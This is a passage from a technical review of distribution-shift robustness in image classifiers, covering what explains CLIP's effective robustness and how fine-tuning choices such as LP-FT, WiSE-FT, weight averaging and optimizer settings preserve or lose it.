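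Some of CLIP's advantage comes from matching its class names to the test set, which has little to do with vision. For example, the video test set YouTube-BB has a class called "person", which ImageNet lacks. An ImageNet model's prediction counts as correct there if it is "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver", whereas CLIP can use the word "person". Building a classifier for each test set from its own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few sets.

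Radford and colleagues then trained a classifier on CLIP's features using the ImageNet training labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly (the next section covers this drop). CLIP differed from earlier models in its data, loss function, use of language and scale, so it was unclear from these results where its robustness came from.

### Five possible causes

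In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: training set size, training distribution, language in training, language prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

Testing the effect of language requires a dataset whose pictures have both class labels and real captions. ImageNet had no captions, but much of it came from Flickr, and an old release listed each picture's web address. Fang and colleagues used these addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training pictures, creating ImageNet-Captions. The captions are realistically messy. They are in 127 languages, though 90% are in English, and one picture of a payphone has the title "A Phone Call at Night". For 94% of the pictures, the class name appears somewhere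 in the text.

They trained a CLIP model on the pictures and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the same pictures with class labels. Both fell on roughly the same line on most of the shifts, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP model from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

These models had low accuracy, which makes the comparison less sensitive. The best model trained on captions alone reached 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. Trend lines for different training data tend to meet near random guessing, so a benefit of language could be hard to see at such low accuracy. Training on the same pictures with captions of the form "a photo of a payphone" gave 50.5% on ImageNet. Training on all of ImageNet with such captions gave 76.6%, and the captions behaved like ordinary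 class labels. But they contain no more information than the labels.

A second experiment did the opposite, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures that produces a robust CLIP model. Fang and colleagues started from a network pretrained on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches differently altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. They did not use a language model.

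| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet. Captions still supplied the labels, so language was useful as an easy way to label varied pictures. Fang and colleagues also attribute the robustness to the pictures and say that language makes it easier to train on a broad set of them.

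In over a hundred experiments with different prompt templates, class names and random words around the class name, some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses also raised effective robustness and lowered accuracy, as with the half-random model in the worked example. SimCLRv2 and two other self-supervised methods had little or no effective robustness when pretrained on ImageNet, so the contrastive loss did not help either.

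Fang and colleagues ruled out training set size without a new experiment, citing subsampling results from Taori's and Miller's groups. Those experiments used reduced versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and did not test sets of hundreds of millions of images. Ruling out size leaves the training distribution as the explanation, which the YFCC experiment also supports directly.

Later work mostly agrees. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared models with the same architecture and found that the most robust were zero-shot CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data, YFCC-15M, CC-12M, LAION or DataComp (the last three are also collections of captioned web pictures). CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions and supervised ImageNet models were not robust. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) is more cautious. It calls the source of CLIP's robustness an open question and notes that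 Fang's group worked with low-accuracy models.

### Six sources of web data

If the pretraining distribution matters, some distributions should give more effective robustness than others. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six sources of captioned images and tested them on four distribution shifts from ImageNet.

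| Source | Pairs | Origin | Shifts on which it did especially well |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 15 million | Flickr | – |
| LAION | 15 million | Web pages collected by Common Crawl | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | 12 million | Web pages | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 12 million | 350 Reddit forums, mostly photographs | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | 15 million | Stock-picture site | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
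| WIT | 5 million | Wikipedia | – |

No source was best on every shift, and all six followed the same line on ImageNetV2. Wikipedia, though carefully curated, did not necessarily do better than sources with minimal filtering.

Combining data sources averaged their robustness rather than combining their strengths. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell on a line between those of the two sources. Doubling the data by using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line. As the share of LAION rose from zero to 100%, the line moved gradually from YFCC's to LAION's. Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model, and the result fell on the line of a single model trained on the equal mixture. A developer can therefore estimate a mixture's robustness before training on it.

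They explain the averaging with a linear model similar to the Gaussian one that Miller's group analysed, but with a training distribution that can differ from both test distributions. Each distribution has a direction $\theta$ that separates the two classes and a signal-to-noise ratio $r$. A classifier trained on $n$ examples with $d$ features has the accuracy

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{test}}) = \cos(\theta_{\text{test}}, \theta_{\text{train}})\cdot r_{\text{test}}\cdot\frac{r_{\text{train}}\sqrt{n/d}}{\xi},$$

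where $\xi$ measures how much noise the training algorithm adds. When one divides the OOD version of this formula by the ID version, the last factor cancels:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\cos(\theta_{\text{OOD}}, \theta_{\text{train}})\; r_{\text{OOD}}}{\cos(\theta_{\text{ID}}, \theta_{\text{train}})\; r_{\text{ID}}}.$$

For a given pair of test sets, only the training distribution can change the slope, not the amount of data or the algorithm.

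In a hypothetical example, the two test sets are equally noisy, their directions are 80 degrees apart, and the training directions lie between them in the same plane.

| Training data | Angle to ID direction | Angle to OOD direction | Slope | OOD accuracy at 90% ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 20° | 60° | 0.53 | 75.2% |
| Source B | 40° | 40° | 1.00 | 90.0% |
| Equal mixture | 30° | 50° | 0.74 | 82.9% |

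The mixture's direction is an average of the two sources' directions, so its slope is always between theirs. Mixing can't do better than using the better source alone, but it can do better than picking one source at random.

Nguyen and colleagues partly assume their conclusion about algorithms. In their theory, every algorithm recovers the training direction on average and differs from others only in the amount of noise. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a ridge penalty that turns the classifier in another direction, as in the two-feature case.

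In the same theoretical model, filtering data can improve robustness. The makers of LAION used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to score how well each picture matched its text and discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the filtering model is more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered data, training on only the examples it agrees with gives a slope between those of the two models. In this theory, filtering can therefore bring a new model closer to the filtering model's robustness but not beyond it. Nobody has tested whether LAION meets the condition, because that would require training on the unfiltered pool.

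### What counts as in-distribution

Every result above uses ImageNet accuracy as the in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis, but CLIP did not train on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this choice matters by comparing models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test set. When plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models. The order mostly reversed when the horizontal axis was accuracy on a test set made from YFCC. In both plots, the models that had not trained on the horizontal axis's data looked robust because their accuracy on that data was low for their general ability.

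Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies at once. With $x$ for accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ for accuracy on a test set from the other training source, the baseline is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b,$$

and effective robustness is again the measured OOD accuracy minus $\beta$. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. Shi and colleagues fitted it to models trained on each source alone and on mixtures of the two. YFCC and LAION have captions instead of labels, so they made the second test set by matching captions to ImageNet class names.

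The table gives average effective robustness in points over four shifts (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet).

| Comparison | Trained on | $\rho$, ImageNet accuracy only | $\rho$, two ID accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | Both | +0.73 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
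| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | +5.96 | −0.00 |
| ImageNet and LAION | Both | +3.32 | +0.16 |

The LAION models are 11 points better than the ImageNet models when the fit uses only ImageNet accuracy, but the difference disappears when it uses two ID accuracies. The second accuracy also improves the fit, raising $R^2$ for ImageNet-R from 0.216 to 0.982 in the LAION comparison. The same method accounts for most of the advantage that ImageNet models have on CIFAR-10.2, where their average $\rho$ falls from 3.91 to 0.56.

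Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. That is correct under their definition, but models can lie on a common plane more easily than it may seem. In Nguyen and colleagues' linear model, a mixture's training direction is a weighted sum of its sources' directions, so its probit accuracies on any three test sets are a weighted sum of the sources' probit accuracies, up to a common factor. Every model trained on either source or any mixture of them therefore lies in one plane, even if one source is far better than the other for recognising sketches. A $\rho$ near zero then means that accuracy on LAION-like pictures predicts the advantage on sketches. The advantage remains, and someone choosing between two models with equal ImageNet accuracy would still do better under these shifts with the one trained on LAION.

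The result on training choices agrees with that of Fang and colleagues. If language supervision or the contrastive loss added robustness beyond what the training data provided, CLIP models should lie above the plane, but on average they did not.

Some downloaded models, which Shi and colleagues left out of the fit, did deviate from it. CLIP models trained on LAION by the OpenCLIP project had a $\rho$ of 7.49 on ImageNet-R, compared with 39.80 when $\rho$ was computed from ImageNet accuracy alone, but they averaged only 1.30 over the four shifts. SLIP, which adds SimCLR to CLIP training, averaged 3.19 when trained on YFCC, with a wide spread across models. WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, averaged 4.68 with LAION pretraining. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from SLIP and WiSE-FT, because both may change what counts as the training distribution.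 Their way of computing $\rho$ also requires knowing that distribution, so it can't be applied to models with private training data, such as OpenAI's CLIP.

### Predicting robustness from the kind of mistake

Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, look for a measurement on ImageNet alone that works for both kinds of model. They use the severity of a model's mistakes. WordNet, the dictionary-like hierarchy on which ImageNet's classes are based, places "cat" and "dog" close together and "cat" and "car" far apart. If the right class is $y$, the model's answer is $y'$, and $N(y,y')$ is the lowest node in the hierarchy that includes both (their lowest common ancestor, or LCA), then the LCA distance is

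$$D(y', y) = f(y) - f(N(y, y')),$$

where $f$ is the information content of a node, which is larger for more specific nodes. Suppose that information content is measured in bits and every class is equally likely. If the lowest node containing cats and dogs covers 125 of 1,000 classes, mistaking a cat for a dog costs $\log_2 125$, or about 7. If only the top of the hierarchy contains both cats and cars, mistaking a cat for a car costs about 10. The model's score is its average distance over the pictures it gets wrong.

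The idea is that mistakes reveal which features a model relies on. Ostriches often stand on grass, so a model that associates them with grass may confuse them with lions, while one that uses their long legs and necks will confuse them with flamingos. A painting of an ostrich also shows the legs and neck, but may not show the grass.

Across 36 vision models trained on ImageNet labels and 39 vision-language models such as CLIP, average LCA distance on ImageNet had a strong linear relation to accuracy on ImageNet-derived OOD sets, but ImageNet accuracy did not predict the difference between the two groups. A simulation compared a model that used features tied to the hierarchy with one that used confounding features. The first model had lower ID accuracy, but also lower LCA distance and higher OOD accuracy.

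A correlation across two groups of models can be misleading, because if one group is more robust, any property that differs between the groups will correlate with OOD accuracy. The evidence would be stronger if LCA distance also predicted which of two ImageNet models with equal accuracy is more robust. *LCA-on-the-Line* reports that aligning a model's predictions with the class hierarchy, through soft labels or prompts, can improve generalization, which suggests that the correlation doesn't only reflect which models were trained on captions.

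### Quantity, diversity or similarity to the test pictures

Pretraining data could improve robustness by being larger, more varied, or more like the test data. More data of the same kind raises accuracy but doesn't move the line, at least on shifts with a clean trend. This seems to hold over a wide range of sizes, since the OpenCLIP project reports that its models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's models trained on 400 million.

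The amount of data may matter differently when the data are used only to pretrain for another task. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues studied this mainly on iWildCam and found that the amount of pretraining data had the most influence on the effective robustness of fine-tuned networks. Using a quarter of the ImageNet classes with four times as many pictures per class did not change it. These results are compatible with the subsampling experiments, which varied the amount of ID data instead.

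Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse" distribution, but their experiments compare ImageNet with YFCC and do not measure diversity. If diversity meant more sources, the mixture of YFCC and LAION should have been more robust than either alone, but it fell in between. If it meant more classes, Taori and colleagues should have seen an effect on robustness when they cut the classes from 500 to 125, and they did not.

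Similarity to the test pictures may explain which of the six sources did best on which test set. Shutterstock, which sells drawings as well as photographs, did best on sketches, and RedCaps, whose pictures are mostly people's own photographs, did best on ObjectNet's household scenes. CLIP can also do poorly on pictures unlike its training data. It gets only 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, less than logistic regression on the raw pixels, and Radford and colleagues found almost no pictures resembling those digits in its training set. They describe CLIP as an attempt to get around brittle generalization by making all data effectively in-distribution. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) finds that CLIP's advantage over standard models is largely confined to natural shifts.

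Copies of test pictures in the training data explain little of CLIP's gains. Radford and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of pictures from 35 evaluation datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The largest estimated effect on a dataset's overall accuracy was 0.6 points, on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs. ObjectNet can't overlap because its pictures are newer than CLIP's training data. The search could have missed some copies among 400 million pictures, but it would have to miss a great many to account for gains this large.

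Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether CLIP's robustness comes from training images that closely resemble the test images without being copies of them, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed images from LAION until the rest were no more similar to the OOD test sets than ImageNet's training images are, then retrained CLIP. Accuracy dropped on some test sets but remained high overall, so close resemblance explains only part of CLIP's robustness. They removed the images nearest to the test images, but a web collection may still contain many sketches and paintings that aren't especially close to any one test image. The data therefore seem to help by covering many kinds of image, including those in the test, and neither the number of images nor the number of sources reliably measures that coverage.

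## Fine-tuning choices that keep or lose a pretrained model's robustness

Pretraining on other data can lift a model above the line, but people usually then fine-tune the model on data from their own task. This can lower its accuracy under shift, as it did when Radford and colleagues fitted an ImageNet classifier to CLIP's features. Fine-tuning involves the same choices as training from scratch, such as the learning rate, the optimizer and the stopping point, but in fine-tuning they can change effective robustness by almost ten points. These choices might create this robustness, or they might only determine how much of the robustness from pretraining remains.

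### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested networks after every epoch of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six ImageNet-pretrained networks, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and measured effective robustness $\rho$ on CIFAR-10.1. They also took large ResNets pretrained on Google's JFT images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and tested them on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

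In each case $\rho$ rose, peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and then declined. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 it disappeared by the time training converged. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet some remained, and Andreassen and colleagues don't know why. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point.

A falling $\rho$ does not mean that the model is getting worse under shift. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1 is

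$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = 0.8318 \cdot \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) - 0.4736.$$

Suppose a checkpoint has 92% ID accuracy and 85.6% OOD accuracy. The line predicts 82.6% OOD accuracy, so the checkpoint's effective robustness $\rho$ is 3 points. Later the same network reaches 97% ID and 91.8% OOD accuracy, which is what the line predicts, so $\rho$ has fallen to zero. The later checkpoint is still the better choice because its OOD accuracy is 6.2 points higher.

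Peak $\rho$ depended mostly on data. Among networks pretrained on random fractions of JFT, it rose with the number of images up to about 32 million and then levelled off, perhaps because the number of pretraining steps was fixed. For a network pretrained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet, further training on the usual 1,000 classes before moving to CIFAR-10 lowered peak $\rho$ by about one point. Larger networks generally peaked higher, although the smallest JFT-style ResNet was an exception when pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. The learning rate, the loss function and whether the last layer or the whole network was trained made little difference.

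At their peak effective robustness, the networks also got pictures right that standard models got wrong. Mania and Sra had guessed that CLIP does this, and Andreassen and colleagues confirmed it. Every standard model in their collection misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test pictures. A JFT network stopped at its peak got 237 of these right, about a tenth, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Once the JFT network had converged, its mistakes resembled those of the standard models.

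Limiting how much a model forgets its pretraining task did not reduce the decline in effective robustness, $\rho$. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet dropped from 69% to 39% accuracy there by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, which kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but $\rho$ was no better. Fine-tuning with the original ImageNet labels did not help either, nor did gradually removing the easy CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy on the old task is therefore a poor measure of what the network loses.

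### Feature distortion and LP-FT

A year later, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proposed a mechanism for part of this loss of robustness. Standard fine-tuning replaces the pretrained network's last layer (the "head") with a randomly initialized one and trains all the layers together. Linear probing instead trains only the new head.

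Their theory uses a network with two linear layers, $f(x) = v^\top B x$, where $B$ computes the pretrained features and $v$ is the head. For training inputs $X$ with answers $Y$, the gradient of the squared loss with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

The gradient's final factor is $X$, so the gradient is zero along any direction orthogonal to all the training inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of ID examples but leaves those of OOD examples partly unchanged. The head, which all examples share, adapts to the changed features and then gives wrong answers on the unchanged ones.

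In an invented example, a model has two inputs and one feature. The pretrained feature already computes exactly the right answer, $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. In the training data, $x_2$ is always zero.

- Linear probing finds a head of 1, which is correct everywhere.
- Full fine-tuning starts with a head of 0. The head and the feature's weight on $x_1$ grow together until their product is 0.6, which happens at 0.67 and 0.90. The weight on $x_2$ is still 0.8, so the network multiplies $x_2$ by 0.53 instead of 0.8.

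Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but the fine-tuned network is wrong by a third on any input that varies only in $x_2$. Stopping early does not help, because at no time during training is the head 1 while the feature is intact. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the pretrained features are good enough and the OOD data contain directions absent from training, the OOD error of fine-tuning has a positive lower limit at every moment. The limit grows with the head's initial error,

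$$\varphi^2 = \left|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\right|,$$

where $v_0$ is the initial head and $v_\star$ the ideal one. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has the lower ID error, because it can correct them.

This suggests a two-step recipe, LP-FT, which trains the head alone and then fine-tunes the whole network starting from that head. In the example above, the head would start at 1 and nothing would need to change. Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten shifts, choosing all settings by ID validation accuracy. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the shift changes the subtypes within each class, so a model might train on black bears and be tested on polar bears.

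| Shift | ID: fine-tuning | ID: linear probing | ID: LP-FT | OOD: fine-tuning | OOD: linear probing | OOD: LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Entity-30 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | 97.1 | 96.5 | 97.8 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.6 | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
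| FMoW, North America to Africa and Europe | 56.5 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average over all datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

LP-FT beats ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 9.6 points OOD. DomainNet inflates this average, since fine-tuning did badly there even on ID data, but the lead is still about 8 points without DomainNet.

The most useful comparison for effective robustness holds ID accuracy fixed. Kumar and colleagues picked earlier checkpoints from the CIFAR-10 runs so that LP-FT and fine-tuning both had exactly 97.2% ID accuracy. On STL-10, LP-FT scored 90.2% and fine-tuning 81.8%. The initial values of a single layer changed effective robustness by more than eight points, far more than any ordinary setting seems to in the sweeps of networks trained from scratch.

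The networks' features also moved roughly as the theory predicts. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167, while LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009. The ID and OOD distances differ only slightly, so the better evidence for the theory is that LP-FT changes the features much less than fine-tuning does and is more accurate under shift.

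The advantage depends on the conditions in the theorem. With features from an older pretraining method whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, fine-tuning beat linear probing on Living-17 both ID (96% to 92%) and OOD (71% to 66%). Fine-tuning also did better on CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is small. All three CIFAR-10.1 results are within a point of the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted, which predicts 92.5% for fine-tuning, 82.3% for linear probing and 92.9% for LP-FT. That would explain why they saw no difference on CIFAR-10.1 between training the last layer and training the whole network.

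### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

LP-FT limits the damage during fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, instead let ordinary fine-tuning run its course and then move the weights part of the way back. Their method, WiSE-FT, takes a weighted average of every parameter:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

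At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original zero-shot model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the fine-tuned one. Trying another value of $\alpha$ needs no further training. The table shows results for a medium-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16) fine-tuned on ImageNet. The five shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies, using the trend line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 (slope 0.9225 and offset −0.4896 on the logit scale).

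| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Average of five shifts | $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 58.1 | +6.5 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 62.5 | +4.3 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 63.5 | +2.7 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 63.0 | +1.9 |
| 0.6 | 82.4 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 61.9 | +1.1 |
| 0.8 | 82.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 58.9 | +0.9 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 53.8 | +0.5 |

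Intermediate values of $\alpha$ in the table do better than either end. At $\alpha = 0.5$, which Wortsman and colleagues recommend as a default, the model is slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the fine-tuned model and nine points more accurate under shift. At $\alpha = 0.45$, its ImageNet accuracy is 81.2%, practically the same as the fine-tuned model's, and its average accuracy under shift is 63.3%, which is 9.5 points above the fine-tuned model's 53.8%.

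Unlike in the other columns, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (last column) falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises, and no mixture has more of it than the zero-shot model. WiSE-FT still gains a lot of ImageNet accuracy while losing less robustness than fine-tuning alone.

The results on the largest CLIP model are similar. Fine-tuning raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average under shift from 73.4% to 68.6%, while WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 0.5$ reached 86.8% and 76.9%. On ALIGN, a similar model from Google, however, WiSE-FT with the same $\alpha$ lowered the fine-tuned model's ImageNet accuracy from 88.2% to 86.3% while raising its average under shift from 75.0% to 78.4%. WiSE-FT helped even on iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP has a macro F1 of about 15, and raised the fine-tuned model's OOD score from 39.9 to 46.1.

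It is surprising that averaging weights works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and averaging two networks trained from different random starting points gives a network no better than guessing. When two networks share a starting point, however, error often stays low along the straight line between their weights, and fine-tuning seems to leave CLIP close enough to its starting point for this to happen. If only the head is fine-tuned, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, which makes it easier to study why averaging helps. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet images, so each tends to determine the combined prediction where it is more accurate. The members of the ensembles that Abe and colleagues tested lacked these complementary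 strengths because they had all learned from the same data.

Many training programs keep an exponential moving average of the weights, $\mu_t = \beta\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\theta_t$, which can have almost the same effect as WiSE-FT. If the average starts at the pretrained weights, they make up a fraction $\beta^T$ of it after $T$ steps. With $\beta = 0.9999$ and 10,000 steps, that is 37%. Wortsman and colleagues show that this is exactly WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 1 - \beta^T$, where the pretrained weights are mixed with a moving average that excludes them. Varying $\beta$ moved their models along the WiSE-FT curve.

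*Model soups* (2022) extends the averaging to many fine-tuned models. A hyperparameter search produces dozens of models from one pretrained network, and people normally keep the best and discard the rest. A uniform soup averages all their weights, while a greedy soup adds models one at a time and keeps each only if held-out accuracy does not fall. For a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) with data augmentation held fixed, interpolating between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights often traced nearly the same curve regardless of the other hyperparameters. Both soups did better than this curve, and interpolating from a soup back towards the pretrained weights raised accuracy under shift further.

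### Learning rate, optimizer and weight decay

Wortsman and colleagues also varied ordinary fine-tuning settings. With ten epochs of training, learning rates of $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$ and $3 \cdot 10^{-6}$ gave accuracies that differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift. Raising the rate from $10^{-7}$ to $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$ gained 5 points on ImageNet and lost 8 under shift. Someone tuning on ImageNet accuracy would choose the less robust model without seeing the loss. No single setting they varied, including a penalty for moving away from the zero-shot weights, matched the best points on the WiSE-FT curve.

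This seems to contradict Andreassen and colleagues, who found that the learning rate hardly mattered. But they checked this on only one network and one shift, CIFAR-10.1, where every network ended up at the line anyway. The large differences for CLIP are averages over shifts that include sketches and renditions, where a pretrained model has much more robustness to lose.

Kumar's team tried two other simple changes on Living-17, each with three runs. A head learning rate ten times that of the other layers raised OOD accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%, and a penalty that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values raised it to 80.0%. ID accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the 97.1% for plain fine-tuning, so nearly all of the gain is effective robustness. LP-FT had a higher OOD accuracy than either, at 82.6%.

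Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values. In the survey by Miller and colleagues, pretrained iWildCam networks trained with non-zero weight decay followed a separate line, but varying the weight decay did not move CIFAR-10 ResNets off their line. Perhaps shrinking the weights removes useful features from a pretrained network, while a network that starts from random weights has none to lose. This explanation is a guess, and iWildCam's scores are noisy, but it fits the better results from pulling towards the pretrained weights.

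The choice of optimizer matters for a similar reason. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* that AdamW did substantially better than SGD when fine-tuning vision transformers and ConvNeXt models (modern convolutional networks), especially under distribution shift. The gaps were large when the first layer, which turns image patches into numbers, had much larger gradients than the rest of the network. SGD then changes that layer far more than the others, while AdamW largely avoids this by scaling each parameter's update.

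Freezing the first layer, the patch layer, fixed the problem, though it holds less than 1% of the parameters. SGD then did slightly better than AdamW and used less memory (12 bytes per parameter with momentum, against 16 for AdamW). The optimizer therefore mattered mainly because it determined how far this one pretrained layer moved. This helps reconcile the result with that of Naganuma and colleagues, who found that momentum SGD beat Adam on most DomainBed tasks, because most of their networks were ResNet-50s, which have no patch layer.

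### Strong pretrained models and small fine-tuning sets

If fine-tuning mostly removes robustness gained in pretraining, the most robust pretrained models could lose the most. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) tests this with a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB, which fine-tunes a model on one of several ImageNet-based OOD datasets and compares its accuracy on the others with that of the pretrained model. When the fine-tuning set was small, models pretrained on the largest web collections, such as the two billion captioned pictures of LAION-2B, could end up less robust than models pretrained on smaller curated datasets.

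Andreassen and colleagues found that more pretraining data gives a higher peak of $\rho$, but a peak in the middle of fine-tuning is a poor guide to $\rho$ at the end. Feature distortion theory offers one reason why small fine-tuning sets might be worse. Fewer training examples cover fewer directions, so the head adapts to changed features that less of the OOD data shares.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) provides more recent evidence against leaving the pretrained features unchanged. It compares seven fine-tuning strategies on six training domains, including real photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy (61% ± 5%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73% ± 2%), with the other strategies close to full fine-tuning. Kumar's team had found linear probing 24 points ahead of full fine-tuning on DomainNet, which has domains of the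 same names.

ID accuracy may explain part of the disagreement. These OOD scores are not corrected for it, and linear probing usually fits the task less well, so its lower OOD score could be what its lower ID accuracy predicts. Kumar's DomainNet result may also be unusual, because fine-tuning did worse than linear probing there even on ID data, with a training set of only about 20,000 images. The two results suggest that freezing the features is a poor general rule. LP-FT and WiSE-FT are safer, since both allow the features to adapt.

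### Whether any of this helps a model trained from scratch

If these methods created robustness, they should also help networks without pretraining, but most of them cannot be applied there. In a network with random weights, LP-FT would fit a head to random features, but the theorem behind it assumes nearly perfect features. WiSE-FT needs a starting model that already works. Freezing the first layer also needs one, because that layer has learned nothing in an untrained network.

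The benefit also seems to depend on what the pretraining set contained. For CIFAR-10, Living-17 and Entity-30, Kumar's team used a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures. The pictures in Living-17, Entity-30 and STL-10 (the OOD test for CIFAR-10) also come from ImageNet, so pretraining had already included pictures like those in the OOD tests. On Living-17, a network trained from scratch reached 92.4% ID and 58.2% OOD, while LP-FT reached 97.8% and 82.6%.

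One result suggests that fine-tuning methods can do more than preserve robustness. When Shi and colleagues corrected for accuracy on both ImageNet and the pretraining source, WiSE-FT models still had more effective robustness than zero-shot CLIP models. Combining two models with different expertise may therefore add robustness that accuracy on the two sources does not predict, but this still requires a pretrained model.

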